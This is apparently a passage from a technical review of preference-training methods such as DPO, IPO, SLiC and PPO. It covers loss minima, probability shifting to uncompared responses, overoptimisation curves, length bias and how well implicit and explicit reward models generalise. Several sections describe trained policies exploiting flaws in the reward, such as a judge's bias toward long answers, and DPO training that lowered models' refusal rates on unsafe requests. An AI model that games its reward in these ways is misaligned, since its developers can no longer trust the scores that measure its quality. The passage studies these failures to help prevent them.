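Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can find by fully optimising a fully trained reward model also minimises the DPO loss. The example shows that the converse is false. The proof builds on DPO's derivation. A policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss for the policy's implicit reward, so the lowest DPO loss can't be below the lowest reward model loss. The best policy for a fully trained reward model has an implicit reward with the same gaps between responses as the model's reward, so its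 DPO loss equals that lowest reward model loss.

### What happens if the reference model can write C

The converse fails only because the reference model gives C a probability of exactly zero. Language models give every token some probability, so every response is possible, and any policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward. If the policy minimises the DPO loss, its implicit reward also minimises the reward model's loss. An unrestricted reward model could have learnt that reward, so the two sets of policies are then the same.

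Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest equally between A and B. A fully trained reward model scores B so low that the policy never writes it. At β = 1, if the reward model wrongly scores C 4 points above A, the best policy gives C a probability of

0.01 · e⁴ / (0.495 + 0.01 · e⁴) ≈ 0.52.

An explicit reward model therefore does not prevent the failure. No comparison includes response C, so its reward score and its probability under DPO both depend entirely on how each network generalises from other responses.

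The methods still differ during training. If PPO's policy gives C a probability of 0.52, about half of the responses it samples are C. Each incurs a KL penalty of log(0.52/0.01), or about 4, which cancels nearly all of C's advantage in score. The reward model would have to overrate C by about 6.1 for its probability to reach 0.9. A developer can also read the sampled responses and ask annotators to judge them. Offline DPO doesn't sample responses during training, and its loss is the same whether C has a probability of 0.02 or 0.9.

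Fisch and colleagues prove a version of the result in which the reference model can generate every response. They assume that each response has its own parameter and appears in only one comparison. A policy then minimises the DPO loss if it never generates a rejected response and gives every preferred response some probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to responses outside the dataset.

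### Why the loss has many minima

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues extend the argument to any number of comparisons and to other losses that depend on the same gap. They treat training as a regression in which every possible response to every prompt has an unknown log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), and each comparison constrains the difference between two of these log-ratios. There are far more responses than comparisons, so many changes to the policy leave all these differences unchanged. If such a change makes the compared responses less likely, the lost probability can move to an uncompared response. The loss therefore has infinitely many minima that give probability to responses outside the dataset.

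In their example, one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability minimises the DPO loss. The policy can give A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, or 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the loss does not determine the probability of C, which no annotator compared. The conflicting labels keep the optimal log-probability gap between A and B finite, but the problem also arises without them, as the example with a single comparison shows.

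A reward model is not the only way to remove this freedom. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, show that the DPO loss has the same gradient as

−β · E(s(y) · log π(y)) + ½ · E(KL(½ ‖ σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))).

Here s(y) is a response's win rate minus ½, r is the implicit reward, and the KL term measures the divergence between two coin flips with the given probabilities of heads. The first part raises the probability of responses that usually win. The second part makes all the implicit rewards more similar. It needs no labels, but DPO calculates it only for labelled pairs.

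If a developer could calculate the second part over every possible response, the best policy, if one exists, would multiply the reference probability of every uncompared response by the same constant. Responses that win more than half the time would get a larger multiplier, and those that win less than half the time would get a smaller one. Nobody can list every response, so the proposed method treats all the uncompared responses to a prompt as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the compared responses.

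### Three losses on a small tree

These results show which policies minimise the loss, but not which ones training produces. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this on a tree small enough to track every sequence. A policy chose one of three actions at each of three steps, so there were 27 possible sequences. They trained a small recurrent network to imitate three of these sequences, then trained it on a single comparison between two of them.

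The experiments used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a direct preference method whose loss is zero once the gap in implicit reward reaches 1. With all three methods, a substantial share of the probability moved to just a few sequences outside the comparison, and the probability of the compared sequences fell, sometimes sharply. The trends were similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, but repeated runs varied a lot, and in some DPO runs the preferred sequence kept much of its probability. One would expect this variation if many different policies minimise the loss.

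The experiment's data is deliberately scarcer than it would be in practice. The experiment also included no PPO runs, so it cannot show whether an explicit reward model would have helped.

### PPO and DPO on the same tasks

Xu and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on a synthetic task with eight prompts and eight possible responses, one of them correct for each prompt. The comparisons covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO made several uncompared responses more likely than they were under the reference model, in one case raising the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave some uncompared responses high scores, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learnt the correct answers. With only eight responses, PPO samples each one often, so the KL penalty works much better here than it could with the far larger set of responses a language model can produce.

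SafeRLHF is a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues treated the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They began with Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They repeated the experiment after further fine-tuning the model on safe responses from SafeRLHF, to reduce the mismatch between its own responses and those in the preference dataset. Separate evaluation models scored the results.

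| Fine-tuning data | DPO, safe responses | DPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe responses | PPO, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 55.4% | −4.19 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Alpaca and SafeRLHF | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Reducing the mismatch raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points, while PPO had little room to improve. Discarding pairs in which both responses were unsafe also improved DPO, raising its safety rate to 80.8% and its helpfulness to 2.46. PPO did better on the same filtered data, with a safety rate of 92.6% and helpfulness of 5.88.

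PPO lost its lead when the training data also excluded pairs in which both responses were safe. DPO then reached 95.8% safety and a helpfulness score of −2.86. PPO reached 94.9% and −8.04, and its policy often refused to answer. The remaining pairs rewarded only safety, and PPO optimized that reward more fully than DPO did. The runs may not have started from the same fine-tuned model, but the result contradicts the paper's claim that PPO always performs better.

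Xu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, a form of online DPO that works in rounds and uses a learned reward model to judge responses. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after four, though helpfulness stayed near −3. This suggests that the fixed dataset caused much of DPO's safety problem. But iterative DPO also adds an explicit reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

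On the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF, again with Llama-2-7B, a separate reward model gave the fine-tuned model an average score of 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, a margin small enough to be due to chance. Training only on the helpfulness subset of the data lowered PPO's score to 0.602 and DPO's to 0.544, barely above the fine-tuned model's.

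CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems. For each problem, a model writes 1,000 programs, tests them on public examples and submits ten for hidden tests. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter system from 2022, held the previous record.

| Model | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| AlphaCode-41B | 16.4% |
| Code Llama 34B, fine-tuned | 15.2% |
| Then DPO | 0% |
| Then iterative DPO | 3.2% |
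| Then PPO | 22.4% |

After one pass over the data, the DPO policy wrote many meaningless fragments of code, as one would expect if probability had moved to responses unlike any in the dataset. However, PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases, not from a learned reward model. PPO's success therefore shows that reliable feedback on a policy's own outputs is valuable, but it is not evidence that a learned reward model generalises better than DPO.

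PPO also needed careful tuning. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. The rate rose to 44.4% after the researchers rescaled the learning signal, used larger batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. The last change weakens the KL penalty that their theoretical case for PPO relies on.

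### When preferred responses become less likely

Many researchers have found that DPO lowers the probability of preferred responses as well as rejected ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on test data, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the two responses gradually fell during training.

Some decline in the log-probability of preferred responses is normal during DPO. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these responses first. If the responses are typical of what the reference model writes, the average of log(π/π_ref) over them is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that win rates first rose as this average fell, and dropped only later.

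Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, reached a similar conclusion with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Policies that gave preferred responses a higher probability remembered facts better, but did not reliably win more comparisons with other models. A slightly lower probability made outputs more varied and improved performance on new prompts. Shi and colleagues identified two signs that the probability of preferred responses has fallen too far. The first is a drop in the combined probability of the ten most likely next tokens, which makes the output more random. The second is that the probability among those ten becomes concentrated on fewer tokens, which suggests that other tokens have overtaken those in the preferred responses.

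When training makes a response less likely, the lost probability often goes to whatever was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes this to a "squeezing effect" of the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a training step lowers the third. A gradient step of size 1 raises the first token's score by 0.7 and the second's by 0.2, and lowers the third's by 0.9. The new probabilities are 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02, so the second token becomes less likely even though nothing in the data counted against it.

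When DPO lowers the probability of a rejected token, it also raises the probability of other tokens that could appear in that position. If the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text, DPO's upward push on the preferred token cancels this side effect. After the two responses diverge, the rejected tokens follow text that the preferred response does not contain, so nothing cancels it. In a small test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) left the model's most likely response out of the training pairs. DPO still made that response more likely, although it was not a preferred one.

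Online training can have the same effect. *SPS* (2026) derives this effect for reinforcement learning, where it happens when an update lowers the probability of responses that were already unlikely.

### When the loss of probability does harm

Whether a drop in the preferred response's probability matters depends on which responses become more likely instead. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models on a single prompt that called for a one-word answer. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", became much more likely. IPO gave similar results.

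Their explanation rests on how a language model scores words. The model represents the text so far as a vector and scores each word by the dot product of that vector and the word's own vector. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose the first coordinate runs from negative to affirmative and the second measures emphasis, with "No" at (−2, 0), "Never" at (−3, 1) and "Yes" at (2, 0). The direction is then (1, −1), and the three scores change in proportion to −2, −4 and +2. "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both. Similar answers can have this effect because subtracting one vector from the other removes most of the meaning they share.

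Razin and colleagues found the same problem when they used DPO to try to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two responses to every request, and refusals were preferred over compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model ranked them. Training lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test requests. Because the models had generated the training responses themselves, the initial mismatch that Xu and colleagues describe cannot explain the result.

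Razin and colleagues do not claim that such harm is common, since developers have often used DPO successfully for general instruction following. To find the pairs most likely to cause it, they add up the model's internal vectors over each response, giving H₊ for the preferred response and H₋ for the rejected one, and calculate

H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖².

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. In tests on UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores consistently caused larger falls in the probability of preferred responses, while subsets with low scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls.

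On the safety data, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred responses also kept refusal rates from falling, but raised them less.

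## Overoptimisation measured in DPO, IPO and SLiC

The DPO, IPO and SLiC losses barely constrain how likely the policy is to produce responses that no annotator compared, so training could keep lowering the loss while the policy's responses get worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, including Chelsea Finn, measured whether this happens in language models. Rafailov and Finn are also two of DPO's inventors.

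### Win rates that rise and then fall

The experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, then trained it for one pass over about 92,000 comparisons of such summaries. They tried all three losses at seven values of β for each model size, 63 combinations in all. At several points in training, the model summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared each summary with the one in the dataset. The researchers randomised the order of each pair because GPT-4 is biased by position.

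With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew, much as the gold reward had in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Runs with a weak KL penalty reached their highest win rates after about a quarter of the data (about 23,000 comparisons, or 180 updates), then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. The learning rate had reached its full value only 30 updates before this peak. Each run had few checkpoints, so the true peak may be somewhat earlier or later. DPO and SLiC showed similar trends in a smaller test on HH-RLHF with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

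### Refitting the reinforcement learning formula

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the win rates with Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, d(a − b·log d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. The formula's root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

However, a quadratic in d fitted about as well, and the formula that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, d(a − b·d), has that form. The win rates therefore support a curve that rises quickly, flattens and then falls, but they do not show which of the two laws direct preference methods follow.

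A win rate is also an imperfect substitute for a gold reward. It cannot exceed 100%, and it starts above zero because the fine-tuned model wins some comparisons before preference training begins, whereas the formula gives zero at d = 0. The fitted coefficients therefore can't be compared directly with those for gold rewards.

### Model size and choice of loss

The 1-billion-parameter models moved much further from the reference model at the same β, and their win rates were lower and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none with IPO.

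In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger reward model raised the peak gold reward, while policy size hardly affected where the peak fell. Direct preference methods use one network as both the policy and the implicit reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other. The benefit of size in the Pythia runs is consistent with the earlier result, but these runs cannot show whether it comes from the larger policy or the larger reward model.

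IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than DPO and SLiC at the same β, and overoptimised less. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had predicted this, although part of the difference at equal β may be due to IPO's stronger penalty.

SLiC's results suggest that unlimited reward gaps are not the only cause of overoptimisation. SLiC performed much like DPO, even though it never pushes the gap in implicit reward towards infinity. Unlike IPO, however, it does not pull the policy back when the gap grows too wide.

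### Longer and longer answers

Length is the best-studied feature that DPO exploits. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on two datasets in which annotators slightly favoured longer responses. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in HH-RLHF, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in TL;DR. The DPO policies' responses were on average about twice as long as those in the datasets, far longer than this small preference would suggest.

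Length explained little or none of the variation in implicit reward for responses in the preference dataset, but 30–46% for the policies' own responses. A test on held-out comparisons could therefore miss this length bias, which appears mainly in text that the policy writes.

To counter it, Park and colleagues subtracted α times the response's length from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeated the DPO derivation. The loss becomes

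−log σ(m + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)),

where m is the gap in implicit reward and |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer. The length term is then 1, so length already accounts for part of the preference. At the start of training, the factor that scales the update falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the factor rises to 0.73.

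At the same β, the length penalty shortened responses without significantly changing win rates. With a weak KL penalty, the length-penalised policy produced responses about as long as those of standard DPO with a strong KL penalty, but its win rate was almost 20% higher on HH-RLHF and almost 15% higher on TL;DR.

Park and colleagues also proposed that length explains why DPO peaks early. On HH-RLHF at β = 0.1, standard DPO reached its highest win rate in the first tenth of a pass over the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's. With the length penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two passes and ended higher, at less than 40% of the KL divergence. They suspected that standard DPO had quickly exploited GPT-4's own bias towards long answers and then learnt little else.

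Length does not fully explain the overoptimisation. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added the length penalty to their 2.8-billion-parameter runs on TL;DR, win rates still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. The penalised policies did better once the researchers corrected for length, but worse than standard DPO at small KL divergences.

Response length explained much more of the variation in log(π/π_ref) for the 1-billion-parameter model's own responses than for the larger models'. It also explained more in runs that stayed close to the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a policy relies on the simplest feature available when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference model. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, output length did not correlate significantly with the probability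 of preferred responses.

### Why held-out accuracy is a poor stopping signal

In the Pythia runs, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking held-out comparisons was a poor substitute for a paid judge in deciding when to stop training at the peak. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relationship with win rate. For IPO the relationship was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The value of the loss was no more informative.

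Each measurement used only 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points from sampling alone. A weak relationship within one model size could have gone undetected, but it would be of little use for choosing a checkpoint.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* found that stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss did not select the best checkpoint.

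As with an explicit reward model, accuracy on the dataset's responses need not carry over to those that the policy writes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues add an explanation for why a small β might make matters worse. They interpret a language model's next-token scores as estimates of future reward. Let q be the estimated reward from continuing with a particular token. The estimated value of the text so far is then

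β · log(Σ π_ref · e^(q/β)),

where the sum runs over every possible next token, including those that never appear in the preference dataset. Suppose q is 1 for tokens that together have 99% of the reference probability, and the model wrongly gives q = 3 to a token with the remaining 1%. The estimate is 1.06 at β = 1 but 2.54 at β = 0.1. With a weak KL penalty, one overrated token can dominate the estimate even if the model ranks the dataset's own responses correctly. This remains an interpretation, since the experiments did not measure such errors directly.

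The practical lesson is to judge new responses from the policy several times during the first pass through the training data. Shi and colleagues' two warning signs in the next-token probabilities take less work to check and can supplement these judgements.

### Is the decline overfitting?

A decline within the first quarter of a single pass through the data cannot come from memorising repeated comparisons, because each comparison is new to the policy. The loss on each batch before the update is therefore close to a held-out loss. TL;DR contains several summaries of the same post, so some text may recur, but far less than in a second pass.

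The policy can still pick up quirks, such as the preference for length, from comparisons that it sees once. The Pythia results may also have a different explanation, because people supplied the labels but GPT-4 judged the results. A policy could have lost by learning human preferences that GPT-4 does not share.

An experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes this explanation less likely to be the main one. The same gold reward model labelled the TL;DR comparisons and judged the policies. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and a weak KL penalty, DPO's score still peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined.

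The early decline is therefore best described as overoptimisation, although Dai and colleagues would call it overfitting. The distinction matters because limiting training to one pass prevents the model from memorising repeated data, but it did not prevent this decline. Over several passes, overoptimisation and memorisation may both contribute.

### Evidence from larger models

The Pythia study used one main dataset, models below 7 billion parameters and a language model as judge. It included no PPO runs, so it does not show whether direct preference methods decline more or less than standard RLHF.

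Shi and colleagues extended the finding to larger models and a different dataset. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for at most one pass over 62,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback and used a reward model to compare its responses with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Performance could fall after about 1,000 updates, roughly halfway through the pass, even as the gap between preferred and rejected responses widened. This happened with both DPO and IPO, so IPO's good result with the largest Pythia model does not hold everywhere. A 35-billion-parameter model trained on a larger, private dataset behaved similarly.

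Experiments from 2026 have also found declines in newer models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* reports that DPO's win rate against its starting model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct, was well below 50% by the second pass over TL;DR. *Provably avoiding over-optimization* found declines in two 7-billion-parameter models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 over several passes through UltraFeedback. Repeating the data could have contributed to the declines in both studies.

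### Changing the loss or the penalty

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the lack of normalisation in the implicit reward, partly because existing explanations do not cover both methods with a reference model and methods without one. Because of this disagreement, proposed remedies target different parts of the training process.

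Nguyen and colleagues locate the problem in DPO's KL penalty. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − (β/2)·h + (β²/8)·h²,

where h is the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The second term favours a wider gap, and the third restrains it. If both responses come from the current policy, the third term acts like a KL penalty. In offline training the responses are fixed, so this restraint becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference model.

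Their remedy is importance sampling, which reweights old data to represent a new distribution. It multiplies each comparison's loss by

(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) · (π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)),

with a cap to prevent a few comparisons from dominating. If training has made the preferred response half as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the weight is 0.05. Training often makes both responses less likely, so the weights shrink and learning gradually stops.

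On TL;DR, importance-sampled DPO (IS-DPO) avoided the decline at β = 0.01. Its KL divergence from the reference model levelled off at about 30, and this did not require a validation set to decide when to stop training. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other methods and achieved a higher win rate.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained policies on two other datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, at β = 0.05. The first two columns of the table give win rates against the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. The other columns give results on two public benchmarks after training on UltraFeedback. χPO is a variant of DPO with a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model.

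| Method | HH-RLHF, reward model as judge | HH-RLHF, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beat DPO on every measure, though only slightly on the two benchmarks. The length penalty scored 2 points above DPO when judged by the reward model but 13 points below when judged by GPT-4.

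The argument for importance sampling assumes that the responses in the preference dataset came from the reference model. In the UltraFeedback experiment they came from other models, so the argument does not apply. The importance weights also carry no information about responses that were never compared, so they can only stop the policy from moving further towards those responses.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but adjust β for each comparison. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the policy would behave if β were slightly lower or higher by moving the current policy's next-token scores slightly away from the reference model's or towards them, which takes little extra computation. If the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one as β falls, the method uses β/(1 + ε) for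 that comparison. If this happens as β rises, it uses β/(1 − ε). Otherwise β stays the same. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the choices are about 0.099, 0.101 and 0.1. The average over the batch becomes the starting β for the next update.

The comparisons given a higher β tended to be those the policy was least certain about. A higher β enlarges the DPO update, so these comparisons had more influence on training.

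On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy had a win rate of 46.4% with ε-DPO and 40.3% with DPO. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy, the rates were 35.6% and 26.8%. Lee and colleagues took the DPO results from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gain. In their own runs with Gemma 2 on HH-RLHF, ε-DPO's best win rate across four values of β was also higher than DPO's. But a better final policy does not show that further training would be harmless. IPO illustrates that restraint does not guarantee quality, since it scored below DPO on the same AlpacaEval 2 test, at 35.6% with Llama 3 and 20.3% with Mistral.

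*Provably avoiding over-optimization* tests an ensemble instead. It splits the comparisons into parts, trains a DPO-style policy on each, and combines the policies so that a response is likely only if every policy makes it likely. This resembles taking the lowest score from several reward models, as Coste and colleagues did. With two parts for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama 3.1, win rates rose and then levelled off. Splitting the data further made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each policy had less to train on. The ensemble also improved on DPO with Yi-34B, but it generates text more slowly than a single policy.

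## DPO's implicit reward against an explicit reward model on new data

The studies of overoptimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC did not train an explicit reward model on the same data, so they cannot show whether one would have judged new responses more accurately. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model on the same preference pairs, then measured how often each reward ranked the preferred response above the rejected one.

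### Six datasets

Each reward was trained on comparisons from one of three datasets: UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF. It was then tested on held-out comparisons from that dataset and on comparisons from the other two, Nectar, WebGPT and a set of human-labelled summaries. The explicit reward models were trained for one pass over the data and DPO for two, which gave each its best validation accuracy on UltraFeedback.

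The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of experiments on data from the same source and in 95% on the other datasets. These percentages count a narrow lead the same as a wide one. The table gives the underlying accuracies, averaged over three random seeds.

| Model | Training data | Same source, explicit | Same source, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
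| Gemma-2B | Chatbot Arena | 75.3% | 74.6% | 62.2% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 64.1% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-7B | Chatbot Arena | 79.1% | 81.2% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7% | 75.3% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5% | 79.9% | 69.0% | 67.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | 78.8% | 81.1% | 64.6% | 62.6% |
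| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 70.7% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6% | 81.7% | 69.2% | 66.4% |

Lin and colleagues report that on unfamiliar data, DPO's implicit reward trails the explicit reward model by 3 points on average and by 7 at most. The largest gap in the table is 4.9 points, but on RewardBench the implicit reward of the Gemma-2B policy trained on HH-RLHF trailed by 6.9.

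Both rewards were less accurate on new datasets, and the drop was much larger than the difference in accuracy between them. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new annotators used different criteria. But both rewards were scored against the same new labels, so different criteria alone do not explain why the implicit reward usually lost more accuracy.

The implicit reward sometimes scored higher than the explicit reward. For Gemma-2B, it did so in 4 of 15 results on individual datasets, by at most 1.3 points. After training on Chatbot Arena, it also scored higher on RewardBench, at 60.1% against 56.3%.

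*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, shows a similar difference but with fewer controls. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO averaged 55.4, while several explicit reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 62 and 70. However, the explicit models came from other developers and may have had better training data.

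### New prompts or new responses

Moving to another dataset usually changes both the prompts and the responses. Lin and colleagues separated the two changes in further tests with Gemma-2B.

To change the prompts, they trained both rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles judged by the same group of annotators. To change only the responses, they trained on UltraFeedback and kept its validation prompts, but generated new responses with two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with iterative DPO. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs using UltraFeedback's original procedure.

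The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests. The result for new responses is more relevant to RLHF, because the policy keeps producing text unlike the preference dataset. The result for news articles contrasts with Rafailov and colleagues' test, in which a DPO policy kept its lead over PPO after the same move from Reddit to news. A policy with a less accurate implicit reward is therefore not necessarily worse.

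### What each reward reads from the network

DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model can share almost the whole network and the same loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces their difference in accuracy to the last step, which turns the network's internal vectors into a reward.

An explicit reward model computes the dot product u · h, where u is a learned vector and h is a vector representing the whole prompt and response. The implicit reward sums β log(π/π_ref) over the response's tokens, so it depends on the probability of each token.

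Suppose the only training comparison prefers "yes" to "no", and training changes only the last layer. Let the first coordinate of each word's vector measure agreement, with "yes" at (1, 0) and "no" at (−1, 0). If u starts at zero, a gradient step of size 1 moves it to (1, 0). The explicit model then gives "certainly", at (0.8, 0.3), a reward of 0.8 and "nope", at (−0.7, 0.2), a reward of −0.7. It ranks them correctly although neither appeared in training.

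DPO instead raises the next-token score of "yes" and lowers that of "no". The scores of "certainly" and "nope" stay the same, so their probabilities change by the same factor and their implicit rewards remain equal. Razin and colleagues prove that this holds for any one-token responses absent from the training data, whatever the vectors are, so the implicit reward's accuracy on them stays at 50%, counting ties as half. The explicit model eventually ranks at least as many pairs correctly as the direction that best separates the training data, including every pair that direction gets right. This does not conflict with Im and Li's more favourable guarantee for DPO, which concerned new statements with familiar answers.

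With longer responses, training can even lower the reward of a good paraphrase. Take a token a in a new response and a token b in the preferred training response. Their contribution to the change in the new response's reward is proportional to the similarity of the vectors for the text before each token, multiplied by

1[a = b] − P(a | text before b) − P(b | text before a) + Σ_v P(v | text before a) · P(v | text before b).

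The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "yes", "certainly", "no" and "nope" probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in both places. If b is "yes", the expression is 0.5 when a is "yes" and −0.4 when a is "certainly". The second value is negative, even though the two words mean the same thing, because they compete for the same probability. Tokens in the rejected response contribute with the opposite sign.

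### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues first tested this mechanism with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They trained four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer a few set phrases of agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", over phrases of disagreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these phrases perfectly, even for new statements. On paraphrases of them, the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

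An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, and the wording may explain it. Two of the rejected training phrases began with "My judgement", and both paraphrases of agreement began with "My response". A reward that had learnt to penalise an opening "My" would rank the paraphrases the wrong way round. That would still be a failure caused by particular tokens, but other paraphrases might have brought the accuracy closer to 50%.

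A more realistic test used 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After five training passes, the implicit and explicit rewards both ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the test responses, and three other test sets covered mathematics and code.

| Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
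|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward outperformed the implicit reward on every version of UltraFeedback. Both did 6 to 7 points worse after paraphrasing, so the gap between them hardly changed, while translation narrowed it. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary held-out responses already differ from the training responses mainly in their wording, which would explain why the gap existed even without paraphrasing or translation.

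The evidence was clearer when both rewards were trained on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. Both scored about 97% on held-out pairs from that dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which have a different surface form, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and DPO's implicit reward scored 51.5%.

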